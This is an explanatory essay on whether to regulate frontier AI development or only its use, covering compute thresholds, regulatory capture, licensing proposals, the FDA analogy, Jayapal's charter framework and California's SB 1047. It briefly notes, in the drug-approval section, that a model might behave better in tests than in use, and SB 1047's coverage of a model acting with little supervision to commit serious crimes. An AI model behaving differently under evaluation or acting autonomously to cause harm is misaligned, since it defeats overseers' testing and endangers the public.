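# Regulating the development of frontier AI or only its use: the objections from liberty, innovation and regulatory capture

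## Rules on building AI, on using it and on the companies that make it

A government regulating artificial intelligence has to decide whom its rules will bind and when. Most of the argument since 2023 has been about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies train them at great expense, and many other businesses build them into products. Development rules govern the making or release of such a model, however people later use it. Use rules govern a person or organisation that applies an AI system to some purpose, such as screening job applicants. Company rules govern a large developer as an organisation and may require it, for example, to publish its safety procedures, report incidents or protect employees who raise concerns. Lawyers call this last approach entity-based regulation.

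The dispute is mostly about development rules. Critics say these rules restrict individual freedom, slow innovation and protect established companies, and that rules on use and on corporate conduct are enough. Supporters answer that some harms arise before anyone outside the developer has used the model, and that others are irreparable.

Public debate often fails to distinguish the approaches. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, and criticizes the media for describing them all as "AI legislation". Journalists have called both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI laws. Colorado's act deals with bias in automated decisions and SB 53 with catastrophic risks from frontier models, so someone could consistently support either one and oppose the other.

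### One model, from the chips to a hiring decision

Suppose a Californian developer trains a large language model, lets its own staff use it for several months and then sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a hospital buys the tool. This example covers most of the stages into which Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry.

The developer first needs many thousands of chips. Nvidia holds 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. A government therefore has few firms to watch. American export controls apply at this stage, as did part of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity until President Trump revoked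 the order in January 2025. Such controls affect development by rationing its main input. They are the bluntest available because a shortage of chips holds back medical research as much as weapons research.

Rules on development itself begin with the training run. Under the EU AI Act, a developer who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A licensing requirement would go further by making the developer get permission from a public authority before training or releasing the model.

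Once a model is trained, the developer's own engineers can use it before any customer does. Rules on use apply little to this internal deployment, because no employer has yet screened an applicant with the model and no consumer has bought anything. Rules on development can cover it if legislators write them that way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which concludes that the EU AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that how those duties would work in practice once the model is running remains undeveloped. Rules on companies can also cover internal deployment, since a duty to report an accident need not depend on a sale.

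The next stage is release. The developer in the example keeps the model on its own servers and sells access. It could instead publish the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, so that anyone with the hardware could run and modify it. The developer could not then recall the copies. Pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before release, takes place at this stage. It becomes a licence if the government may refuse the release.

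Use rules apply fully only once the software firm and the hospital are involved. Colorado's act, passed in 2024, requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems, and Illinois has a law on discriminatory AI in hiring. Such laws can bind a developer as well as an employer, but they do so because of what the tool is for, whether it runs on a frontier model or a far simpler statistical program. A regulator also knows the most at this stage, and can set a maximum error rate or a limit on bias and then check real decisions against it.

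Rules on AI companies apply to the developer at every stage. Under California's SB 53, for instance, the attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report safety incidents or to follow its own published safety framework.

Curl and Rozenshtein conclude from this sequence that, in general, the further upstream a government intervenes, the less it knows about how people will use what it is regulating. A model that can write a phishing email can also write an honest marketing email, and one that can discuss virology in detail may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. This is the best technical argument for use rules, but it has limits. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, so a regulator can forbid a model from producing it without knowing anything about the user. Enforcing use rules precisely also requires somebody to monitor very large numbers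 of uses, often a business with neither the means nor much reason to do it. Foreign or anonymous offenders may be out of reach altogether.

### Compute thresholds

A development rule has to specify which models it covers, and legislators usually do this with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American law has many thresholds. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

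For AI the usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Ansari, as of September 2026 the European threshold is in force and the American one no longer applies.

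Heim and Koessler illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year, at full rated speed without interruption. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many.

Lawmakers set thresholds by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, because the capabilities and harms they care about become measurable too late. A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and the public learns what harm it does only after release, but the developer can estimate compute in advance, if only for its own budget. Measuring compute costs little, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Larger training runs have also tended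 to produce more capable models. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts poorer developers. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best available first filter. They say it should trigger notification and testing but should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested, are more cautious and write that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, "may function best" as an initial filter.

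One reason these thresholds go out of date is that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the lowest estimate, and in less than seven months at the highest.

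Developers also use computation differently now. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, the initial large training run, called pre-training, accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a joint post by the research institute Epoch AI and writers connected with Google DeepMind. Developers now rely heavily on later stages, such as training a model to reason at length or to imitate a stronger one. They can also use more computation each time the model answers a question. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counted computation used to run a model.

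The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows over time. A list by Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might belong there. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are estimated to exceed 10^26. Many of these figures are inferred from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

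A legislature cannot correct for all of this by changing the threshold. It would have to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, but the rule would then cover more and smaller developers. If it instead raised the threshold to keep the rule confined to a handful of companies, it would miss models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures and do not claim to know which should take priority. The EU's partial solution is to let the regulator also designate models on other grounds, including test results and the number of business users, and to let a scientific panel alert the regulator to models below the threshold.

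### The objections to development rules

The objection from liberty presumes that people may build things and publish what they have made without permission, and that the state may step in when they harm somebody else. On this view, training a model does not itself harm anybody, and the fraudster who later misuses it is already breaking the law. A rule on development therefore burdens the wrong person, before anyone has done wrong. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that the general law of injury, contract and crime applies equally to everyone, whether or not they enjoy political favour, while statutes written for one technology risk selective enforcement. Dickinson does not oppose all new law, but thinks that legal change in response to technology should be rare, modest and general.

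Supporters of development rules reply that remedies after the event work only if the harm can be repaired and the defendant can pay for it. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side on particular policies, also say that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse, and that liability deters less when the damage exceeds what the wrongdoer owns.

The innovation objection is that nobody, including the inventor, can know in advance what a general-purpose technology will be good for. People find out by trying things. An official who must approve an experiment beforehand can weigh only the benefits somebody can already describe, so the most valuable experiments are the hardest to justify. If an experiment is blocked, nobody notices the loss, because the product never existed. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that legislatures cannot gather the scattered and fast-changing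 information that good detailed rules require. They guess how the technology will develop and write the guess into law, where slow procedures keep it in place long after it has proved wrong.

The reply is that development rules would affect very few experiments. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Whether this answer holds depends on the threshold. It fairly described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025, but it will not describe one fixed at 10^25 if the forecasts for 2028 are even roughly right.

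Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it: early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but does not know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Critics of early rules stress how little governments know at the start, and in American debates their favourite precedent is the lightly regulated internet of the 1990s. Supporters are more concerned that rules will come too late, and they prefer to cite social media.

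According to the incumbency objection, development rules help the companies they are meant to restrain. An incumbent, or established company, has lawyers, testing staff and access to officials. A new rival has few of these, and a volunteer group that publishes an open-weight model may have no revenue at all. A law passed out of fear of the largest AI companies could therefore shield them from competition. The usual reply is that legislators can exempt small developers or set the threshold so high that only rich ones reach it. How well this answers the objection depends on which of two different mechanisms is helping the incumbents.

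### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

A rule can favour large companies without anyone intending it. Much of the cost of compliance, such as writing a safety plan or paying an auditor, is roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million, quite possibly more than its profit. If the legislature exempted every developer with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would not bear this cost.

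| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

An exemption works well as an answer to the fixed-cost problem. It cuts the heaviest burden on any company from 20% to 0.4% of revenue. The smallest covered company now still bears twenty times the burden of the largest as a share of revenue, but 0.4% is unlikely to decide whether a business survives. The exemption also creates a step at the threshold, where one more dollar of revenue brings a $2 million bill.

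Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, such as headcount, because a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. They give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. A size threshold can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Requiring companies to meet both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold would exclude that company, but would still miss a small developer of a powerful model.

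Rules on use also impose fixed costs. A twenty-person business that must audit its hiring software has to cover the cost from limited revenue, just as a small developer that must audit its model does, and there are far more such businesses than small developers. The objection that fixed costs favor incumbents therefore gives no reason to prefer use rules.

The other mechanism is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit rather than the public's. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in 1971, arguing that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to each of a few companies, while its cost to any single consumer is too small to be worth opposing, so the companies organise to get the rule and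 consumers don't organise to stop it. Stigler therefore treated capture as the predictable result of regulation rather than an occasional scandal. Capture doesn't require bribery, as Carvão and colleagues point out. It can also happen because officials depend on the industry for expertise, people move between companies and agencies, and whoever sets the agenda decides which problems are considered. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules on AI in this way.

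An exemption for small firms is a weaker defence against regulatory capture, because a captured legislature can set the exemption to suit the incumbents or require a testing method that only they already use.

But companies can also use their influence over government to block rules. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2018 that highly concentrated industries develop outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. In AI, the worry is that a few developers could gain enough political influence to weaken their own oversight. Industries lobby for or against a rule depending on whether they expect to profit or lose from it, and either counts as capture if the industry's interest prevails over the public's.

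This makes it hard to settle the charge of capture by looking at who supports a bill. A large developer may endorse regulation because it wants to burden its rivals or because it thinks the rule is necessary. A developer that opposes regulation in the name of start-ups may be trying to protect them or to protect itself. The text of the bill is better evidence, because it shows which companies would pay, which would be exempt, and whether the duties would add to what the bill's supporters already spend.

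## Proposals to license the development of frontier models

Licensing is the strictest kind of development rule and one of the oldest proposals for frontier AI. Companies that would have needed a licence were among the first to ask for it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024). Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar call soon afterwards.

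Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The group wanted governments to ensure that safety standards were written, require developers to register and report, and secure compliance, through licences if necessary. They were more hesitant about licensing than Altman, and wrote that it is justified only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches look inadequate. They added that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk.

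In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework that called for a licensing regime for advanced models, according to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024). Congress has not enacted such a regime.

### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to specify who must apply. Anderljung and colleagues would cover general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because the duty would begin before anyone had tested the model. As a first approximation, they suggested covering models trained with more computation than almost any before them, for example more than 10^26 FLOP in 2023. They left out narrow tools, including a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to find poisons, because the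 maker of such a tool knows what it does and a more targeted law can deal with it. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

The law must also specify when a developer needs permission. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, distinguishes three points: assembling the chips, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could instead require a single licence at the start, with conditions that apply throughout. Or it could require a licence only for deployment and have it refused to a developer who had trained the model carelessly.

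Licensing deployment alone would resemble the rules for medicines, but it would not cover a model stolen before release, or a developer that never releases its model and instead uses it to produce inventions for sale. American law already requires permission at an earlier stage for a few activities. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and admit inspectors.

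Before training, the authority could ask the developer to show that it has protection against theft and has assessed the risks of the planned run. Smith would also require tests at regular intervals during training. Before release, the authority would examine tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and of the developer's ability to control it, and outside experts would check the results. The authority could then refuse release, allow it, or allow it with safeguards. This process depends on tests that work, and Smith concedes that the science of evaluation is in its infancy. Leading developers still discover abilities and faults in their models after releasing them.

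Smith considers giving licensing decisions to the Commerce Department, which administers export controls; the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets; or a new agency. He does not choose among them. Any of them would have to hire specialists from an industry that pays well and knows far more than the government does. Anderljung and colleagues warn that this gap in knowledge makes regulatory capture more likely. The precautions they list include a waiting period before former officials may work for the companies they regulated, and regular rotation of staff within the agency.

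A licence would continue to bind the developer after release. The developer might have to monitor what people ask of the model and what it produces, report serious incidents and repeat its risk assessment when users find new abilities. The authority could inspect premises, order audits and, as a last resort, revoke the licence, as financial regulators can with a bank. Revocation works for a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access. The developer can't withdraw copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so the decision to allow its release is in practice final.

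### The case for permission in advance

Supporters of licensing think that compensation, the usual remedy, fails for the worst harms. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, bases this argument on company law. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. According to the article, the state grants this privilege on the premise that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover the harm a company does to others. Insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion. No fund could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI developers themselves describe, so on this view the state has to act beforehand.

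The article responded to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it under contracts it could not cancel. A company with such commitments has a powerful reason to resist a pause, even one its own safety researchers recommend. The article therefore proposes that a licence include a power to halt training or deployment regardless of any contract. It also proposes insurance and compensation funds, but if its main argument is right, these can only be meant for lesser harms.

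This argument depends on whether such catastrophes are likely enough to plan for. The article relies on the warnings in Anthropic's draft prospectus and on a statement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. These warnings are a reason to investigate, but they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

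The spread of finished models gives supporters of licensing firmer evidence. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and gave its trained parameters only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the parameters on several websites. The following month, researchers at Stanford adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Their version was less capable than ChatGPT, and they soon took it offline, but anyone could still follow the published method. Anderljung and colleagues infer that far more people can misuse a powerful model than can afford to create one. Some of them will be criminals or hostile governments, whom rules on use hardly restrain. A licence applies earlier, while the model is still held by a company that regulators can identify and fine.

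Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as an important public good, because it lowers costs and lets academics examine large models. They would hold back only models with potentially dangerous capabilities, until their developers can show that release is safe.

Supporters add that enforcement would be easier because few companies would need a licence, so officials could watch each one closely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) suggest in *An FDA for AI?* that prior approval may work best in an industry with few firms.

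### Enforcement and competition

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, doubt that a government could enforce a licensing requirement. A malicious developer would not apply for a licence. Officials could make data centres report customers who use large amounts of computation, but as training became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers, and this monitoring would have to cover every country.

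Narayanan and Kapoor's example of cheap training is Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight models, which its developers trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days. Their cost estimate of under $1 million is correct at the lowest rental price they give, $1.44 per chip per hour. At the highest, $4.10, the cost is about $2.3 million before any bulk discount. Even at full rated speed, the chips would have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned. Falcon would not have needed a frontier licence, so the example does not show that licensing was unenforceable at the time. It does show how much a small budget can buy, which will matter once better algorithms bring today's frontier capabilities within the same budget.

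Enforcement looks manageable for the largest training runs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these runs need so many chips and so much electricity that the companies renting out the chips can notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that licensing could "buy a few years of time". They mean this as a criticism, but a supporter could accept it, because a few years might be enough to put defences in place. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. The delay would be worth much less if governments did nothing with it.

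Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to leave fewer companies making the leading models, with effects beyond price. When thousands of applications depend on one model, a security flaw in it exposes them all. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software may face the same software at every other employer. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may say to most of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lobbying for licensing itself a form of regulatory capture, because licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology.

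These are real harms of concentration, but the price of computing had already caused much of that concentration without licensing. Licensing makes it worse only if it excludes companies that would otherwise have entered. With a high threshold there are few such companies, and Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies to help smaller ones comply. They accept, however, that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when expert officials run it.

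Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, thinks licences are inherently anti-competitive. In his Brookings essay, he cites the FCC's more than three million radio spectrum licences. The government expected broadcasters to serve the public in return for their licences, for instance by offering a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got many of these obligations weakened or removed, but licence holders kept their protection from competitors and used the resulting wealth to gain political influence.

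The comparison with spectrum licensing is only partly convincing. Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a spectrum licence for one company has to exclude another. A government could license any number of AI developers that met its conditions, as it does with pilots. Wheeler's account of how the public obligations weakened is more troubling for supporters of licensing, because it does not depend on scarcity. But an industry that can weaken licence conditions can also weaken other rules. Wheeler's own alternative is a new federal agency that would hold all AI providers to standards for AI's effects, and it would face the same pressure.

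Wheeler also compares open-weight models to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects unlicensed AI to be just as easy to set up. Such models are weaker than frontier models but good enough for fake video and many kinds of fraud. A frontier licence would not address these harms. Anderljung and colleagues never claimed it would, and they present their proposal as one part of a wider set of policies, so Wheeler's point supports having rules on use as well as a licence.

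### Why drug approval is an awkward model

At the hearing where Altman proposed a licence, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval a company needs before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examine how well this would suit frontier AI. They call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company tests its product in the way the regulator wants because it needs the approval, and it keeps behaving well because it will need approval for its next drug.

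Drug approval relies on a stable product. Every patient in a trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can pool thousands of results. A language model changes whenever a customer trains it further, and its abilities change when somebody connects it to other software. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product, and could not assume that tests of one version hold for another. A statute could require a new application only after a certain amount of retraining, but even a small modification may remove a safeguard.

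Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and a large trial shows how often they occur. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone their probabilities. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

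Ignorance of a model's risk does not clearly favour either side. If nobody can measure the risk, the regulator cannot show that the model is dangerous and the developer cannot show that it is safe. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, and a licence places it on the developer. Carpenter and Ezell warn against making the strictest decision just because somebody can imagine a terrible result.

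Critics also doubt whether officials could monitor developers closely enough. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. A developer could also move to a country with looser rules, though the history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging here. European regulators long had lower standards than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standards without causing the FDA to lower them.

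One reason to control models more strictly than drugs is that thieves can copy and use a model its developer decided not to release, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm if it is never sold. Approval just before sale may come too late, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible for AI. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them, but gave it no general veto over new ones. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962. An AI regulator could likewise use registration and incident reports to learn what to test for before it gains a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell see a danger in learning this way, because crises helped to bring about the stricter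 rules for medicines, and a society might not recover from the worst kind of AI crisis.

### How better algorithms undermine the threshold

The claim that few companies would need a licence depends on a computation threshold that becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the computation needed falls 3-fold a year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. At 6-fold a year, it will take about 4.6 × 10^23. The table gives results for other rates and converts them into the number of A100 chips needed, running for a year at full rated speed.

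| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after three years | A100 chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 380 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 47 |
| 9-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 14 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 1, for about a month |

The 6-fold rate is the central estimate that Ho, Denain and colleagues give in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a common scale of capability. They then measured how much capability rose with extra computation within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. The estimate was 5-fold using the first Llama models, 4-fold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, the result Ho and colleagues trust least. Their full range runs from no improvement to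 50-fold. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

Older evidence points to slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. It also cites a critic who thinks the total may be about ten times too high, which would lower the yearly gain to about twofold.

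Gundlach and colleagues also question how much small developers benefit. Using experiments on small models and other published estimates, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. They attribute most of the remainder to two changes that help more as training runs grow, chiefly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a rate of improvement measured on the largest runs overstates the gain for a developer with a small budget. However, they tested only very small models and extrapolated a long way. Capabilities may also spread faster than Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests, because it excluded models trained to imitate stronger ones, and imitation is an obvious shortcut for a small developer.

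Despite this uncertainty, the argument that few companies would need a licence conflates two claims. The first is that few companies can afford the largest training run of the day. This will probably remain true, because the computation behind notable models has grown about 4-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. The second claim, which is the one that matters for public safety, is that few companies can build a model with a particular dangerous capability. This stops being true within several years unless algorithms improve very slowly.

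If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, an authority that wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to below the European figure of 10^25 within three years. The lower threshold would cover the smaller developers that the high one was supposed to spare. Anderljung and colleagues partly foresaw this, writing that once regulators had identified a dangerous capability, they could cover any training run likely to produce it, even one well behind the frontier. That would protect the public better than a fixed threshold, but it would mean abandoning the promise that few companies would need a licence.

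If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that first requires 10^26 FLOP would need only a training run the size of Falcon's after about four and a half years. If it falls 6-fold a year, this would take under three years. Falling chip prices would shorten both periods. A frontier licence can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability for a while, but a permanent barrier would require ever wider coverage.

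### Representative Jayapal's charter framework

On 1 October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Seattle, proposed the National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to have a public charter to operate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. As of late November the act was a framework for legislation, and Jayapal had not introduced a bill.

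Jayapal's bill would require AI companies to hold a public charter, whereas the proposals of 2023 concentrated on licensing models. It would also license models, requiring high-risk systems to pass tests in government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that the government could withdraw the charter after especially serious misconduct. If the shutdown requirement applied to open-weight models, it would probably prevent their release, since a developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

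Many of the other conditions have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to bargain with unions, give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and pay for copyrighted training material. They could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. In *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, Saxena (2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon's cloud business would have to give up one or the other. Breaking up incumbents in this way is meant to answer the charge that licences protect them.

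Other parts of the proposal make the charge of regulatory capture more plausible. Jayapal compares her charters to those of national banks, but banks get theirs from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. If Congress voted on individual companies, each would have reason to lobby for its own approval and against a rival's. Market value also has the same weakness as the other measures of company size that Bommasani and colleagues advise against. A small developer of a dangerous model would still need a charter from the new authority, but so would thousands of harmless businesses.

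It is impossible to say how many businesses would need a charter, because the framework does not define "AI company". In the earlier example of a hospital that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, the developer of the underlying model would surely need one. The software firm that built the tool might too, and if using AI were enough, the hospital would also need one. Broadband Breakfast notes that the missing details would determine which businesses need charters and what they must separate. A compute threshold goes out of date, as the calculation above shows, but a company can at least use it to determine whether it has to apply.

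The framework's prospects improved somewhat in November 2026, when the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that its plans for AI were still unclear. President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

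## California's SB 1047: duties on developers and the objection from innovation

In 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a milder rule on development than a licence. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe before training and again before release. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing an official's approval for either step, but the state's attorney general could have sued them if they judged it carelessly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Because it never took effect, the best way to test predictions about it is to check them against its text.

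### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting its parameters with additional data, created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

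The bill covered what it called critical harms: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. It did not cover biased hiring or ordinary fraud.

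Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, it could not release the model. These pre-release duties also applied before the developer used the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, so the bill would have covered most internal deployment.

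From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. If the compute cost $200 million, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. The bill voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed this liability on to customers.

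### What the August amendments removed

Many of the best-known attacks on the bill targeted earlier versions. Wiener made large changes in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them from a supporter's point of view. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They would face civil penalties for breaching their safety duties only if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat. The duty to guard against critical harm changed from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, the usual standard in injury law. Wiener also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency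 could lower.

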